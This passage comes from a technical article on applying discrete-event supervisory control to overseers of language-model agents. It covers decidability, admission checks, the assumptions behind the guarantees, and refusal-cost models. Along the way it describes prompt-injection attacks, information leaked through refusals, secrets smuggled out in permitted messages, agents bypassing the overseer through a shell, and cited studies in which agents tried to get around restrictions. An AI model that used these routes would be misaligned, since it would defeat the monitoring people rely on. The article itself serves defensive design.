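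Some tasks remain manageable. An algorithm can explore the combinations one at a time, keeping only the current state of each part, so it needs little memory, though it may take a very long time. If the system and the overseer are each a single diagram, a developer can check a finished policy against any number of rules in polynomial time by checking one rule at a time. The problems can also be solved in polynomial time if the number of parts has a fixed limit, but even with a limit of ten releases, there can be 2.2 trillion states.

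### Several overseers with different views

A company may use several overseers, such as one that sees an agent's emails and another that sees its database queries. In the standard arrangement, an event goes through only if no overseer blocks it. The overseers can produce a given behaviour if and only if it meets two conditions. The behaviour must be controllable, and whenever a blockable event would lead out of it, at least one overseer able to block that event must be able to tell from its own record that the event would do so.

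*The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) shows that checking this condition for two overseers takes polynomial time. The algorithm follows the actual history together with one look-alike history for each overseer. It also works for more overseers, but each additional one multiplies the number of combinations by up to *n*, the number of states. With 100 states, there are up to 100 million combinations for two overseers and 10²⁴ for ten. The tasks that are hard for one overseer remain hard for two, since one overseer is a special case.

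For a single overseer, Yin and Lafortune's algorithm can always determine whether a safe and nonblocking policy exists. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) recounts that this question is undecidable for several overseers in the standard arrangement. With several overseers but no nonblocking condition, it is decidable.

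Other arrangements can enforce rules that the standard one can't. Suppose an agent may copy data between two databases only while both run the same software version, and each of two overseers sees the version of only one database. Neither overseer alone can tell whether copying is legal. But if each sends a hub one bit, meaning "old" or "new", the hub can enforce the rule exactly by allowing copying only when the bits match.

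No algorithm can always decide whether a scheme of this kind exists, as Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, proves. The result already holds for two overseers that can't communicate with each other and send one bit each to a hub without memory, which allows an event exactly when the bits differ. (A hub that looks for agreement is equivalent, because one overseer can flip its bit.)

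The problem is decidable if the hub allows an event when every overseer allows it, or when at least one does. Solving it then takes time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of overseers. Under either rule, an overseer that switches its vote from "block" to "allow" can never cause the hub to block an event. When the hub compares bits, such a switch can cause a block, and the usual algorithms no longer work.

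Letting the overseers send more information doesn't make the problem decidable. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, studied whether several observers' combined records are enough to tell if a history belongs to a given set. This is decidable for one observer but not for two or more. Even two complete records don't show whether an event in one came before or after an event in the other. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) finds the control problem undecidable too when the hub may combine the overseers' decisions in any way.

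A shared log avoids these problems if it immediately shows every overseer all the events that any of them sees, in the order they happened. The overseers can then act as one, and the results for a single overseer apply.

### Working with a simplified model

Designers can often avoid a large computation by leaving events that don't matter to the rules out of the model. They compute a policy for the simplified model, then run that policy alongside the full system. Komenda and Masopust tested this in *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022) on a model of the movable patient table in an MRI scanner, with four sets of rules.

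The most demanding set of rules concerns the user interface. The full model has 3,840 states and 41 events. The rules involve 21 of these events, and Komenda and Masopust hid the other 20 from the overseer. They then tried to directly compute the largest controllable and normal behaviour on a laptop with 15 GB of memory, but the program ran out after 74 minutes.

The simplified model keeps only the 21 events and has 64 states. Building it took 11 seconds, and finding its policy took one more second. Combining this policy with the full model gives exactly the result that the direct computation was meant to find. This result has 211,200 states, and computing it this way took 14 seconds.

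This comparison makes simplification look better than it would in many other cases. In the original scanner model, the overseer sees every event, and the direct computation takes only a few seconds. The policy also allows the same behaviour with the 20 events hidden as it does with a full view. The computation was so much faster on the simplified model because that model contained only visible events, which turned a partial-view problem into a full-view one.

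The savings were smaller for the rules that coordinate the table's vertical and horizontal movement. These rules mention ten events, but a model with only those ten didn't give the right policy. Komenda and Masopust had to keep 16 of the 32 events, which reduced the model from 1,920 states to 320.

If a simplified model leaves out visible events, two histories can look the same in it even though the real overseer could tell them apart. The resulting policy is still safe, but it may be stricter than necessary. Two conditions from control theory, observation consistency and modified observation consistency, rule out such mismatches. The modified condition guarantees that the simplified and full models lead to the same largest normal behaviour.

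It was unclear for years whether an algorithm could check these conditions. Komenda and Masopust claimed in *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* that checking observation consistency is PSPACE-complete, but they withdrew the claim in 2022 because the proof had a gap. In September 2026, Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation: Where Observation Consistency Becomes Decidable* that both conditions are undecidable, even for systems with only five events. The AI systems Claude and Codex had independently suggested the mathematical tool that the researchers used in the proofs.

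This result has little effect on designers who can choose the simplified model. Komenda and Masopust show that both conditions hold if the model keeps every visible event or keeps only visible events. A designer can check this by comparing the list of visible events with the list of kept events. For other models, the conditions can still be checked if every loop in the full diagram contains an event that is both visible and kept, and the problem is then PSPACE-complete. An agent that can retry a hidden step indefinitely, with no visible event in between, doesn't meet this loop requirement.

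### What the worst case means for a particular workflow

A hardness result means that no algorithm is fast on every system of a certain kind, but a particular workflow may still be manageable, as Cai and colleagues' five-vehicle model was. Similarly, undecidability means that no method works for every input, but a designer may well find suitable policies for a particular pair of overseers or prove that there are none.

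The amount of computation depends largely on how strongly the parts of the workflow interact. The rule about freezes applies to each release separately, so a designer with ten releases doesn't need to examine 2.2 trillion states. The overseer can run ten copies of the single-release policy, and the result is just as permissive as a policy computed for all ten together, as long as the releases don't compete for anything. If they share something limited, such as a budget of approvals, a counting rule like Gu and Zhu's can often enforce the limit without searching through states.

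When the computation is still too large, the designer can keep safety and give up some permissiveness. Suppose the designer has proved that blocking everything from the start is safe. During the run, the overseer can then allow an additional event only if it proves within a time limit that nothing forbidden can happen before its next decision and that blocking everything will still be safe at that point. If time runs out, it blocks the event. No forbidden sequence can occur, because the overseer can always fall back on blocking everything. With a faster computer or a better algorithm, it can complete more proofs in time and so block fewer events. But the policy may not be nonblocking, because blocking events when time runs out can leave the agent with no way to finish.

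## Do the guarantees carry over to language model agents?

The theorems hold for any system that fits the model of events and sequences. To apply them to a language model agent, a designer has to decide what counts as an event, which events the overseer can see and which it can block, and then check whether the event model matches the running software.

### Sorting an agent's events

The table sorts events into blockable and unblockable, as Gu and Zhu do, and includes a column on visibility. The last two rows are not in their list.

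| Event | Can the overseer block it? | Does it appear in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call, message or memory write | yes | yes, if it passes through the overseer |
| Tool result | no | yes, unless the designer leaves it out |
| Human decision, such as an approval | no | yes, if people enter it through the overseer |
| Incident or other outside event | no | only if its source reports it |
| Step inside a script that is already running | usually not | usually not |
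| Use of a credential granted in advance | yes, by withholding the credential | only if the service logs it |

When an agent runs a script, one tool call can start hundreds of steps, which raises the question of how much a single event should cover. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) studies overseers that decide about large actions, each standing for several small ones. In its main example, an agent delivers an express parcel that must not be late. The overseer first rules out a route on which bad weather or roadworks could cause a delay, then works out which roads the agent may take on the remaining routes.

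This shortcut can fail if two large actions begin with the same small step. Suppose "archive old records" and "delete old records" both start with a call to the same clean-up script, which then does one or the other by itself. The overseer can't allow archiving and block deletion, because it can only allow or block the script. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that the shortcut works if the large actions can be blocked in the same combinations as the small steps behind them, and the two descriptions otherwise correspond. Taking the most permissive policy for the large actions and filling in the small steps one action at a time then gives the most permissive policy for the small steps. So a designer can treat a script as a single event, but must first check what it might do on its own.

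### The admission rule

In Gu and Zhu's design, each proposal from the agent has to pass four checks before a tool runs:

1. An interface translates the text of the proposal into a step of the model. If no step matches, the proposal fails.
2. A validator checks what the model leaves out, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list.
3. The step must be possible in the model's current state.
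4. The blocking policy must allow the step.

If a proposal fails any check, the agent receives an error and may propose something else.

The last two checks stop different attacks. Suppose a bug report contains a hidden instruction for the release agent to deploy at once, before anyone has approved the patch. The third check rejects the call, however persuasive the instruction was, because starting a rollout requires an unused approval and there is none. Now suppose the instruction is to publish immediately while a staged release is waiting for a freeze to end. Publishing is possible in that state, so the call passes the third check and only the blocking policy stops it.

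An approval in the model can also carry a digital fingerprint of the patch the reviewer saw. The agent can then roll out only a patch with the same fingerprint, so it can't get approval for one patch and release another.

### Four assumptions

A policy that is safe in the model is safe in the running system only if the model and the system continue to correspond. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions that ensure this. The two parts of the fourth assumption have separate rows in the table.

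| Assumption | Example of a failure | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The model starts in the same situation as the system | The model begins with an approval that no human gave | Care in writing the model |
| The model stays in step with the system | The interface mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the staging database | A correct interface that handles one event at a time |
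| The model marks every unsafe situation as forbidden | The list of forbidden states omits credential leaks | Care in writing the model |
| No consequential action by the agent bypasses the overseer | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell | A sandbox, and a trusted broker that holds the credentials |
| No outside event bypasses the overseer | An incident freezes releases, but the overseer never learns of it | Authenticated reports from the source of the event |

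The proof goes one step at a time. The model and the system start in matching states, and each admitted action or reported event changes both in the same way. The policy keeps the model out of forbidden states, and the system is safe whenever the model is outside them. Each failure in the table invalidates one part of this argument, and no blocking policy can make up for it.

Gu and Zhu expect the interface to be the part most prone to error. Incomplete rules also appear to be a serious problem. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which customer-service agents had broken their instructions, and their rules caught about 75% of them. Giving the checker perfect information about the most influential fact, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, raised the share by only 0.3 percentage points. They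 attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules. A proof about the model would not have helped with those runs, because the rules did not forbid what went wrong.

Outside events are also difficult because someone has to report an incident, whereas tool results and approvals can reach the overseer by design. If the overseer receives a report that doesn't fit the model, Gu and Zhu have it stop admitting actions and call a human. This doesn't catch missing or late reports. A freeze can begin at any time, so a late report of one looks normal. Gu and Zhu suggest that the overseer check the current status with the source of freezes before it admits a release.

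Even then, a freeze could begin between the answer and the release. Gu and Zhu therefore also require an admitted action to take effect together with the model's update, with no outside event in between. If the release service runs on another machine, this probably requires a lock that delays any new freeze until publishing is complete.

A designer who can't get reliable reports of freezes can still have a guarantee by treating freezes as hidden events. But every safe policy then blocks all publishing, as in the earlier version with hidden freezes, so the agent can publish with a guarantee only if freezes are reliably reported.

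### Harm through permitted actions

The guarantee covers which actions occur, in what order and how often, but not what they contain. A patch that passes its tests and gets a reviewer's approval may still have a backdoor. A permitted message may go to an address the attacker chose, or carry a secret in its text. Catching these problems depends on the validator, the tests and the reviewer, and Gu and Zhu do not analyse how well the validator catches them.

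Refusals can leak information too. Gu and Zhu describe an attack in which an injected instruction makes the agent attempt a protected action, infer something secret from the refusal, and pass it on through a later call that the overseer permits.

Xiao and colleagues give some idea of which attacks get past an overseer that looks only at the structure of tool calls. They replayed recorded attacks in which a tool's output contained hostile instructions. In 82% of the attacks their system missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. For instance, the injected text only distracted the agent or changed its written reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

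A designer could account for message content by splitting the action "send a message" into "send a message with a secret" and "send a message without one". The policy could then block only messages that contain a secret. However, something has to classify each message, and if another language model does this, the guarantee is only as reliable as that model's classifications.

### When every call passes through the overseer

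Gu and Zhu assume that the overseer knows the model's exact state, and they leave partial observation to future work. The uniqueness theorem for partial views still resolves that case for many agents. The theorem is not specifically about language models, so what follows is an inference from it.

If every tool call, message and memory write passes through an overseer that records it, the overseer sees every event it can block, and the theorem applies. It applies even if the overseer doesn't see tool results, incidents or the steps inside scripts, as long as it can't block them either.

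The tool outputs hidden from Claude Code's overseer are events it couldn't block anyway. Insofar as it sees every call it could refuse, there is a single most permissive safe policy based on what it sees, provided any safe policy exists. The real classifier may be far from that policy, but its designers would not have to choose a target from several safe policies that each allow something the others forbid.

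The condition fails when the overseer grants a power in advance and doesn't see the agent use it. The credential in the read-and-send example is one such power, and network access is another. If the overseer can start a script with or without network access but gets no log of the script's connections, it can block connections that it can't see. As with the credential, the system can either log each connection for the overseer or require the agent to request access in a visible call, which the overseer allows or denies for the whole script.

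The condition can also fail for a filter that reads content but keeps no record of it. Suppose an agent may tell an outside clinic either a patient's name or the patient's diagnosis, but not both, and that each message contains one or the other. The filter can recognise and block either kind, but the log says only "message sent". There are three maximal policies:

- Allow any number of messages with the name, and none with the diagnosis.
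- Allow any number of messages with the diagnosis, and none with the name.
- Allow one message of either kind, then block all further messages.

If the overseer allows both kinds at the start, it can't tell after the first message which kind the agent sent, so it has to block everything from then on. To count as seeing a blockable event, the overseer therefore needs a record of which event it was, not just that something happened. If the filter adds the label "name" or "diagnosis" to the log, all three policies can be replaced by one that allows either kind of message first and only that kind afterwards. The filter has already worked out the label, so storing it takes almost no extra work.

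### Supervising agent programs

Researchers applied Ramadge and Wonham's theory to software agents well before language models could use tools. In *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise (2012) describe the agent by a program that leaves some choices open, such as which object to use next, and use a second program to describe the behaviour that the rules permit. The overseer may be able to block an action in one situation but not in another.

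The method requires that the actions so far determine what remains of the program. A program may perform *a* and then choose between *b* and *c*, but it may not commit to "*a*, then *b*" or "*a*, then *c*" before performing *a*, because the two commitments look the same after *a*. This requirement rules out hidden choices, so the overseer in effect has a full view.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that there is then always exactly one most permissive policy, even if the agent can be in infinitely many states. In their running example, an agent uses objects from an unlimited supply and has to repair any object that breaks. No object may break twice before the agent discards it, and the overseer can't prevent breakages. The most permissive policy lets the agent use an object any number of times until the object breaks. After the repair, the agent may only discard it, since any further use could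 break it again.

A most permissive safe policy always exists only if we count policies that allow nothing. Suppose the agent's only possible first action may lead to a forbidden step that the overseer can't block. The most permissive safe policy rules out that action, so the agent can neither start nor finish. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, no policy in this case is both safe and nonblocking.

With infinitely many states, the overseer can't store its policy in a table with one row per state, so De Giacomo and colleagues have it look ahead during the run. Before it allows a blockable action, it checks whether any series of unblockable actions could then break the rules. It also has to search for a way to finish the run, because otherwise it might allow a harmless action and later have to block the only way to continue. They prove that this procedure permits the same completed runs as the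 most permissive policy. The proof doesn't bound how long the search takes, and with infinitely many states the search might never end.

A language model agent doesn't come with a program of this kind. A designer could write one that allows every sequence of calls the tools make possible. The guarantee would then hold whatever the model proposes, but the policy might block useful actions to guard against sequences the model would never propose.

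### Agents that learn as they go

The 2012 method assumes that the agent learns nothing new during a run. *Online Situation-Determined Agents and their Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2016) removes this assumption. In a case analogous to the paper's abstract example, an agent has to restart one of two servers. Restarting the idle server is harmless, but restarting the one handling live traffic may cause an outage, which the overseer can't prevent once the restart has begun.

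Applied directly, the 2012 method gives two answers: restart the second server if the first is live, and restart the first if the second is live. An overseer that doesn't know which server is live can't use either answer. Banihashemi and colleagues instead define a single policy that depends on what the agent knows at each moment. If the agent has no further information, the policy allows neither restart. If the agent can first check the servers' status, the policy allows it to do so and then to restart the server the check shows to be idle.

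This policy, too, provably always exists and is unique. That fits the condition about blockable events, because the overseer sees every action it can block. It cannot see which server is live, but it has no power over that.

The policy in this work uses the agent's own knowledge, but the overseer of a language model agent may know less than the agent. If the overseer doesn't receive tool outputs, it can't see the result of the status check, so it has to block both restarts even when the agent has just learned which one is harmless.

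### Enforcing rules about the order of calls

Some recent systems for language model agents check each call against a set of rules during the run, without computing a policy in advance. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents one called Agent-C. A typical rule requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before looking up that customer's order. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C turns the rules and the history into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether the run could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If it could, the call goes through; otherwise, the model has to generate a different one.

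Kamath and colleagues prove that each call Agent-C allows leaves such a continuation possible, and that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. If an agent stops before completing a required step, such as closing a file it has opened, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and the guarantee for runs that end normally does not apply. The proofs also assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. Freezes have the same timing problem.

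Agent-C's test would give the most permissive safe and nonblocking policy if the overseer could see and block every event that matters, though Kamath and colleagues don't present it this way. Such a policy can never admit a call that leaves no legal way to finish, and Agent-C's test rejects only those calls. In practice, the solver may fail to reach an answer, in which case Agent-C rejects the call even if it was legal. More seriously, the test checks only whether a good continuation is possible, not whether the overseer can bring it about. In the release system without a publishing step, a rollout could well finish without an incident, so a test of this kind would let it start. To prevent this, the designer would have to spot the danger and write a rule against starting rollouts. Gu and Zhu criticize both Agent-C and the system built by Xiao and colleagues for not using a policy computed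 to stay safe whatever unblockable events occur.

ContrAgent, a system from Xiao and colleagues, uses rules that pair an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For example, if a policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. ContrAgent separates facts that the agent decides, such as its calls and their arguments, from facts that the environment decides, such as tool results and permissions. This separation resembles Gu and Zhu's sorting, but its purpose is to show whether the agent or its environment broke a rule. ContrAgent can keep a bad tool result from reaching the agent, but that doesn't undo what the tool did.

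ContrAgent blocks a call only when the call makes it impossible to satisfy some rule, and it checks each rule separately, so it can let the agent reach a state where the rules can no longer all be satisfied together. Suppose one rule says that an agent that opens a support ticket must later send the customer a summary, and another says that it must not send anything after closing the conversation. The agent opens a ticket and then proposes to close the conversation. Each rule can still be satisfied on its own, so ContrAgent allows the call and later has to block the summary. Agent-C considers the rules together and would not let the agent close the conversation until it had sent the summary. ContrAgent checks its rules for conflicts in advance, but these two don't conflict in general, because an agent can satisfy both by sending the summary first. Xiao and colleagues also note that their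 fast method of checking a single rule may be late to detect that the rule can no longer be satisfied.

Neither weakness matters for plain prohibitions on the agent's own calls, such as "no refund before approval" or "at most two transfers". If only the agent's calls can break the rules, and the overseer sees everything the rules mention, then blocking each forbidden call as the agent attempts it is the most permissive safe policy. Computing a policy in advance is worthwhile when an event the overseer can't block could complete a violation, or when an earlier call could prevent the agent from fulfilling a duty.

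## Does the most permissive policy hinder the agent least?

The most permissive policy doesn't always hinder the agent least. In each situation, it refuses as little as safety allows. But it may let the agent into situations where the agent repeatedly requests forbidden actions. A stricter policy that keeps the agent out of those situations can cause fewer refusals overall.

The classical theory covers only which sequences can occur, so it assigns no penalty to a refusal. For a language model agent, each new proposal after a refusal requires another call to the model, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu therefore measure how much a policy hinders the agent, which they call its intrusiveness, by the expected number of refusals or model calls.

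### The retry model

Gu and Zhu add probabilities to the model of states and events. In each round, one of two things happens:

- The environment moves, for instance because a tool returns a result. This costs nothing.
- The agent proposes an action, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If the policy allows the action, it takes place at a cost *c*. If not, the refusal costs 1, the state stays the same, and the agent later draws from the same probabilities again.

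The designer sets *c* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 0 the total counts only refusals, and with *c* = 1 it counts every model call. The run ends when the task is considered finished, and the designer can add a penalty for bad endings, such as an abandoned task. The comparison includes only safe and nonblocking policies, so a policy that allows a forbidden action is excluded even if it needs fewer model calls.

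### The room

In Gu and Zhu's first example, an agent starts outside a room. It proposes to enter with probability *a* and otherwise proposes to finish its task directly. In the room, it proposes a forbidden action with probability *b* and otherwise proposes to leave, which finishes the task. Entering is safe because the overseer can still refuse the forbidden action. The room could represent a web page with a hidden instruction. Reading the page does no harm, but the agent may then keep trying to obey the instruction.

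The most permissive policy allows both opening moves, so the first call always succeeds. With probability *a*, the agent is then in the room, where each call gets it out with probability 1 − *b*. Leaving takes 1/(1 − *b*) calls on average, so the expected total number of calls is 1 + *a*/(1 − *b*).

A stricter policy refuses entry, so the agent has to keep proposing actions until it chooses the direct route, which takes 1/(1 − *a*) calls on average.

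With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, the most permissive policy needs 6 calls and the stricter one needs 2. With *b* = 0.99, the most permissive policy needs 51 calls and the stricter one still needs 2. The ratio grows without bound as *b* approaches 1.

No safe and nonblocking policy hinders the agent less than the most permissive one on any single visit to a state. The stricter policy saves calls only by changing which states the agent visits.

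The comparison also depends on what the designer counts. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, the most permissive policy causes fewer refusals (0.75 versus 1) but requires more calls (2.25 versus 2), because the detour through the room takes an extra allowed call.

If the developer limits the number of calls per run, the hindrance shows up as failed tasks instead. Suppose the limit is ten calls, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9 again. Under the most permissive policy, a run fails if the agent enters the room and then proposes the forbidden action nine times in a row, which happens in about 19% of runs. Under the stricter policy, a run fails only if the agent asks to enter ten times in a row, which happens in about 0.1% of runs.

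### When to refuse a safe action

Gu and Zhu derive a threshold rule for the general case, in which the overseer refuses a safe action exactly when admitting it costs more than refusing it. Let *J* be the lowest expected cost of finishing from a given state. Admitting the action costs *c* plus the *J* of the state it leads to. Refusing it costs 1 plus the *J* of the current state, where the agent must propose again.

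Counting every call, the total is 1 + 10 = 11 if the overseer lets the agent into the room and 1 + 2 = 3 if it refuses, so it should refuse. In general, it should refuse whenever *b* is greater than *a*.

The values of *J* and the policy depend on each other, but Gu and Zhu prove that the equations have exactly one solution. Computing it takes time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the given numbers. An overseer that remembers earlier rounds can't do better.

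Several policies can share the lowest cost. Suppose that at the start the agent can also read a file or list a directory, neither of which changes the state. Allowing or refusing either action uses one model call. One lowest-cost policy allows only the reading and another allows only the listing, so neither allows everything the other does. The rule allows an action when allowing and refusing it have equal costs, so it gives the policy that allows both. Gu and Zhu prove that there is always a least intrusive policy that allows everything the other least intrusive policies allow.

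The rule can have perverse results if bad endings carry no penalty. Suppose finishing directly means handing the task to a human, and the room contains the real work, which takes ten calls on average. With *a* = 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as before, so the least intrusive policy never lets the agent start the work. If the designer sets the penalty for a handover between eight and twelve calls, the policy allows both options. Above twelve, it blocks the handover. Gu and Zhu count a task as finished when the agent stops or calls a human, so designers who use their method need to set these penalties carefully.

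### Earlier theories of cost

Control theorists knew long before language model agents that the policy with the lowest total penalty may be stricter than the most permissive one. Sengupta and Lafortune (1998), in *An optimal control theory for discrete event systems*, look for the best-performing controller among the acceptable ones. In theories of this kind, events have penalties and blocking them may have a penalty too, so blocking a detour with a high penalty can lower the total. According to Gu and Zhu, no earlier approach both assigns a penalty to an untrusted agent's retries and requires safety for every sequence of proposals.

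Changing what is penalized can reverse the result. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt et al., 2015) assigns a penalty to each action that a controller rules out. One version adds up the penalties over all states, and another accounts for how likely the action would have been to be available. Under the first version, the most permissive policy in the room example gets the lower total, because it rules out one action and the stricter policy rules out two. How often the agent asks for those actions doesn't affect the total.

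Gu and Zhu consider language-measure control the closest method to their own. It gives each state a positive or negative value and blocks any action that leads to a state with worse prospects than the current one. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) states a similar uniqueness result, in which the optimal supervisor is the most permissive of those that perform equally well. Language-measure control treats danger as a negative value that other gains could in principle outweigh, whereas the retry model never gives up safety to lower cost.

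*On Optimal Control of a Class of Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, by Marchand, Boivineau and Lafortune, minimises the worst-case cost when some events are hidden from the overseer. That objective would not suit an agent that can retry without limit, because in the worst case the agent repeats a refused proposal forever.

### Wrong estimates of the agent's habits

The designer has to estimate how often the agent will propose each action. A wrong estimate can't make the policy unsafe, because the threshold rule only removes actions from the most permissive policy. The policy also remains nonblocking as long as the estimate assigns a nonzero probability to every action the most permissive policy allows.

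A wrong estimate can still make the agent much less useful. In Gu and Zhu's example, the designer believes that *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, so refuses entry to the room. In fact, *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01, so the agent nearly always tries to enter and behaves well inside. The stricter policy then takes 100 expected calls, compared with 2 for the most permissive one. A designer who makes the opposite mistake, expecting good behaviour in the room when the agent will behave badly, keeps the most permissive policy and needs 51 expected calls instead of 2.

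An overseer could estimate the agent's habits from logs of past runs, but an injected instruction can change those habits at any time. Gu and Zhu don't yet have a bound on how much worse a policy can get when the estimate is inaccurate. The most permissive policy needs no estimate, which is a good reason to use it when the agent's habits are unknown.

### Scanning before testing

Gu and Zhu also apply the rule to the version of their release agent that has a separate publishing step. The most permissive policy lets the agent choose whether to run the tests or the security scan first.

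The agent's habits in this example are illustrative. While both checks are pending, the agent proposes each with probability 0.425 and otherwise makes an invalid proposal. If it scans first, it then proposes the tests with probability 0.85. If it tests first, it asks to start the rollout with probability *h*, perhaps because of an injected "deploy now" instruction, and otherwise proposes the scan. The overseer always refuses this rollout request because nobody has approved the patch yet.

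A stricter policy could force the agent to scan first, so that it never reaches the state in which it makes premature requests. This has a cost and a benefit:

- At the start, only one of the two checks is now acceptable. The agent needs 1/0.425 proposals on average instead of 1/0.85, which adds 20/17, or about 1.2, refusals.
- Half of all runs would otherwise have started with the tests. Those runs would have had *h*/(1 − *h*) refusals before the scan, compared with 3/17 between the checks when the scan comes first. The average saving is therefore half the difference between these two numbers.

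The most permissive policy is also the least intrusive unless *h* is above 43/60, or about 72%. The table shows how many refusals the premature requests add to an average run.

| When the agent makes premature requests | Most permissive policy | Least intrusive policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after the tests, *h* = 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| after the tests, *h* = 0.98 | 24.4 | 1.2 | 23.2 |
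| after either check, *h* = 0.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent makes premature requests whichever check comes first, so the extra strictness would gain nothing.

The exact threshold depends on invented habits, so we can infer little from it about real agents. Still, in a workflow like this one, forcing the order seems worthwhile only if the agent misbehaves most of the time. An agent that requests a forbidden deployment nine times out of ten has probably been hijacked, and a developer may prefer to stop the run.

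Here too, the least intrusive policy depends on how heavily the designer weighs bad endings. When a freeze interrupts a rollout, the agent can abort it. If the designer counts an abort as worse than about 6.3 refusals, the least intrusive policy blocks the abort and makes the agent wait for the freeze to end.

### Agents that adapt or give up

The retry model assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may adapt, repeat the refused call or abandon the task. Their cost results depend on this assumption, but their safety guarantee holds without it.

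The room example shows how much depends on this assumption. The table again uses *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, with different reactions to a refusal:

| After a refusal, the agent | Most permissive policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| proposes again with the same odds | 6 calls | 2 calls |
| never repeats the refused proposal | 1.95 calls | 1.5 calls |
| gives up at once | 45% of runs fail | 50% of runs fail |
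| gives up after the third refusal | 36% of runs fail | 12.5% of runs fail |
| repeats the refused proposal forever | 45% of runs fail | 50% of runs fail |

The stricter policy has a large advantage only if the agent makes several attempts with similar odds. If the agent learns from each refusal, the gap is always less than one call. If it gives up at once or gets stuck, the outcome depends only on whether it meets a refusal, which is less likely under the most permissive policy for any *a* and *b* between 0 and 1.

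Real agents show several of these reactions. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested an overseer on customer-service tasks with five Qwen models. When the agents were told only that a call had not run, they made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions, or about 1.6 attempts per action. That average is far from the worst case of endless retries, although it could include a few long loops.

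*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with such a loop. An overseer blocked 50 calls in a row, and the agent kept repeating the same three flight lookups until it ran out of steps. The overseer had wrongly demanded user confirmation, which the rules didn't require for lookups.

A failed call can even make a small model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and measured how likely each was to choose the failed call from four candidates. On average, the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the transcript. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, which the model tends to copy. These were ordinary tool errors, but an overseer's refusal reaches the agent in the same form.

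Deleting the failed call from the transcript would make the retry model's assumption true, because the agent would face the same context as before. But Gumaan found that deleting it made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, since a model that always picks its most likely answer will pick the same one again. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong worked much better.

Retries of whole tasks aren't independent either. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) found that a statistical model that treats attempts as independent predicted a 98.6% chance of success within three tries on a set of software repairs, 17.4 percentage points too high. Yang attributes the gap to the failed attempt staying in the context and making later errors more likely.

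Larger agents often persist for too long. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that they could not complete without outside help, for example because the source folder was read-only. The agents usually had enough evidence of this within about eight steps, but in 34.0% of runs they carried on until they had used all 80. Some also tried to get around the restriction. A tool for handing the problem to a human reduced the share of runs that used all 80 steps to 6.7%, though a few handovers came too early. One model rarely used the tool and hardly improved.

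Persisting under restrictions also costs more for some models than others. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) ran 12 coding agents with and without strict limits on network access, files and privileges. Under the strictest limits, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18 points, while its cost per task rose by just 16%. The additional failures were mostly timeouts and wrong solutions, so little of the loss came from agents stopping early. However, seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under these limits.

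A designer could include such habits in the retry model by treating "has just been refused entry" as a separate state with its own probabilities. The model would then have more states and more probabilities to estimate.

Many developers limit the retries. The overseer in *OSGuard* (2026) gives the agent a fixed number of attempts to revise a blocked action, and the one in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) blocks the call permanently after the last attempt and alerts a human. Such limits replace endless retries with interruptions. With Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row, the most permissive policy in the room example would interrupt a person in 36% of runs and the stricter one in 12.5%.

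### Telling the agent what is allowed

The retry model also assumes that the overseer doesn't tell the agent which actions the policy allows. Otherwise the agent could restrict itself to those actions, and its proposals would depend on the policy. Keeping the policy secret also improves security, because an attacker can learn it only one refusal at a time.

Keeping the policy secret considerably hinders a cooperative agent. In the room example, an agent that knew and respected the policy would never be refused. It would need 1.5 calls on average under the most permissive policy and 1 under the stricter one, whatever the value of *b*. A hijacked agent could ignore the policy and keep proposing forbidden actions, so the original calculation would still apply to it.

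Partial disclosure helps somewhat. When Sankar and colleagues' overseer named the violated rule and added a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. For the two-billion-parameter model, attempts per refused action fell from about 1.9 to 1.4. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. Many refused actions should never go through, so a low completion rate is not in itself a failure.

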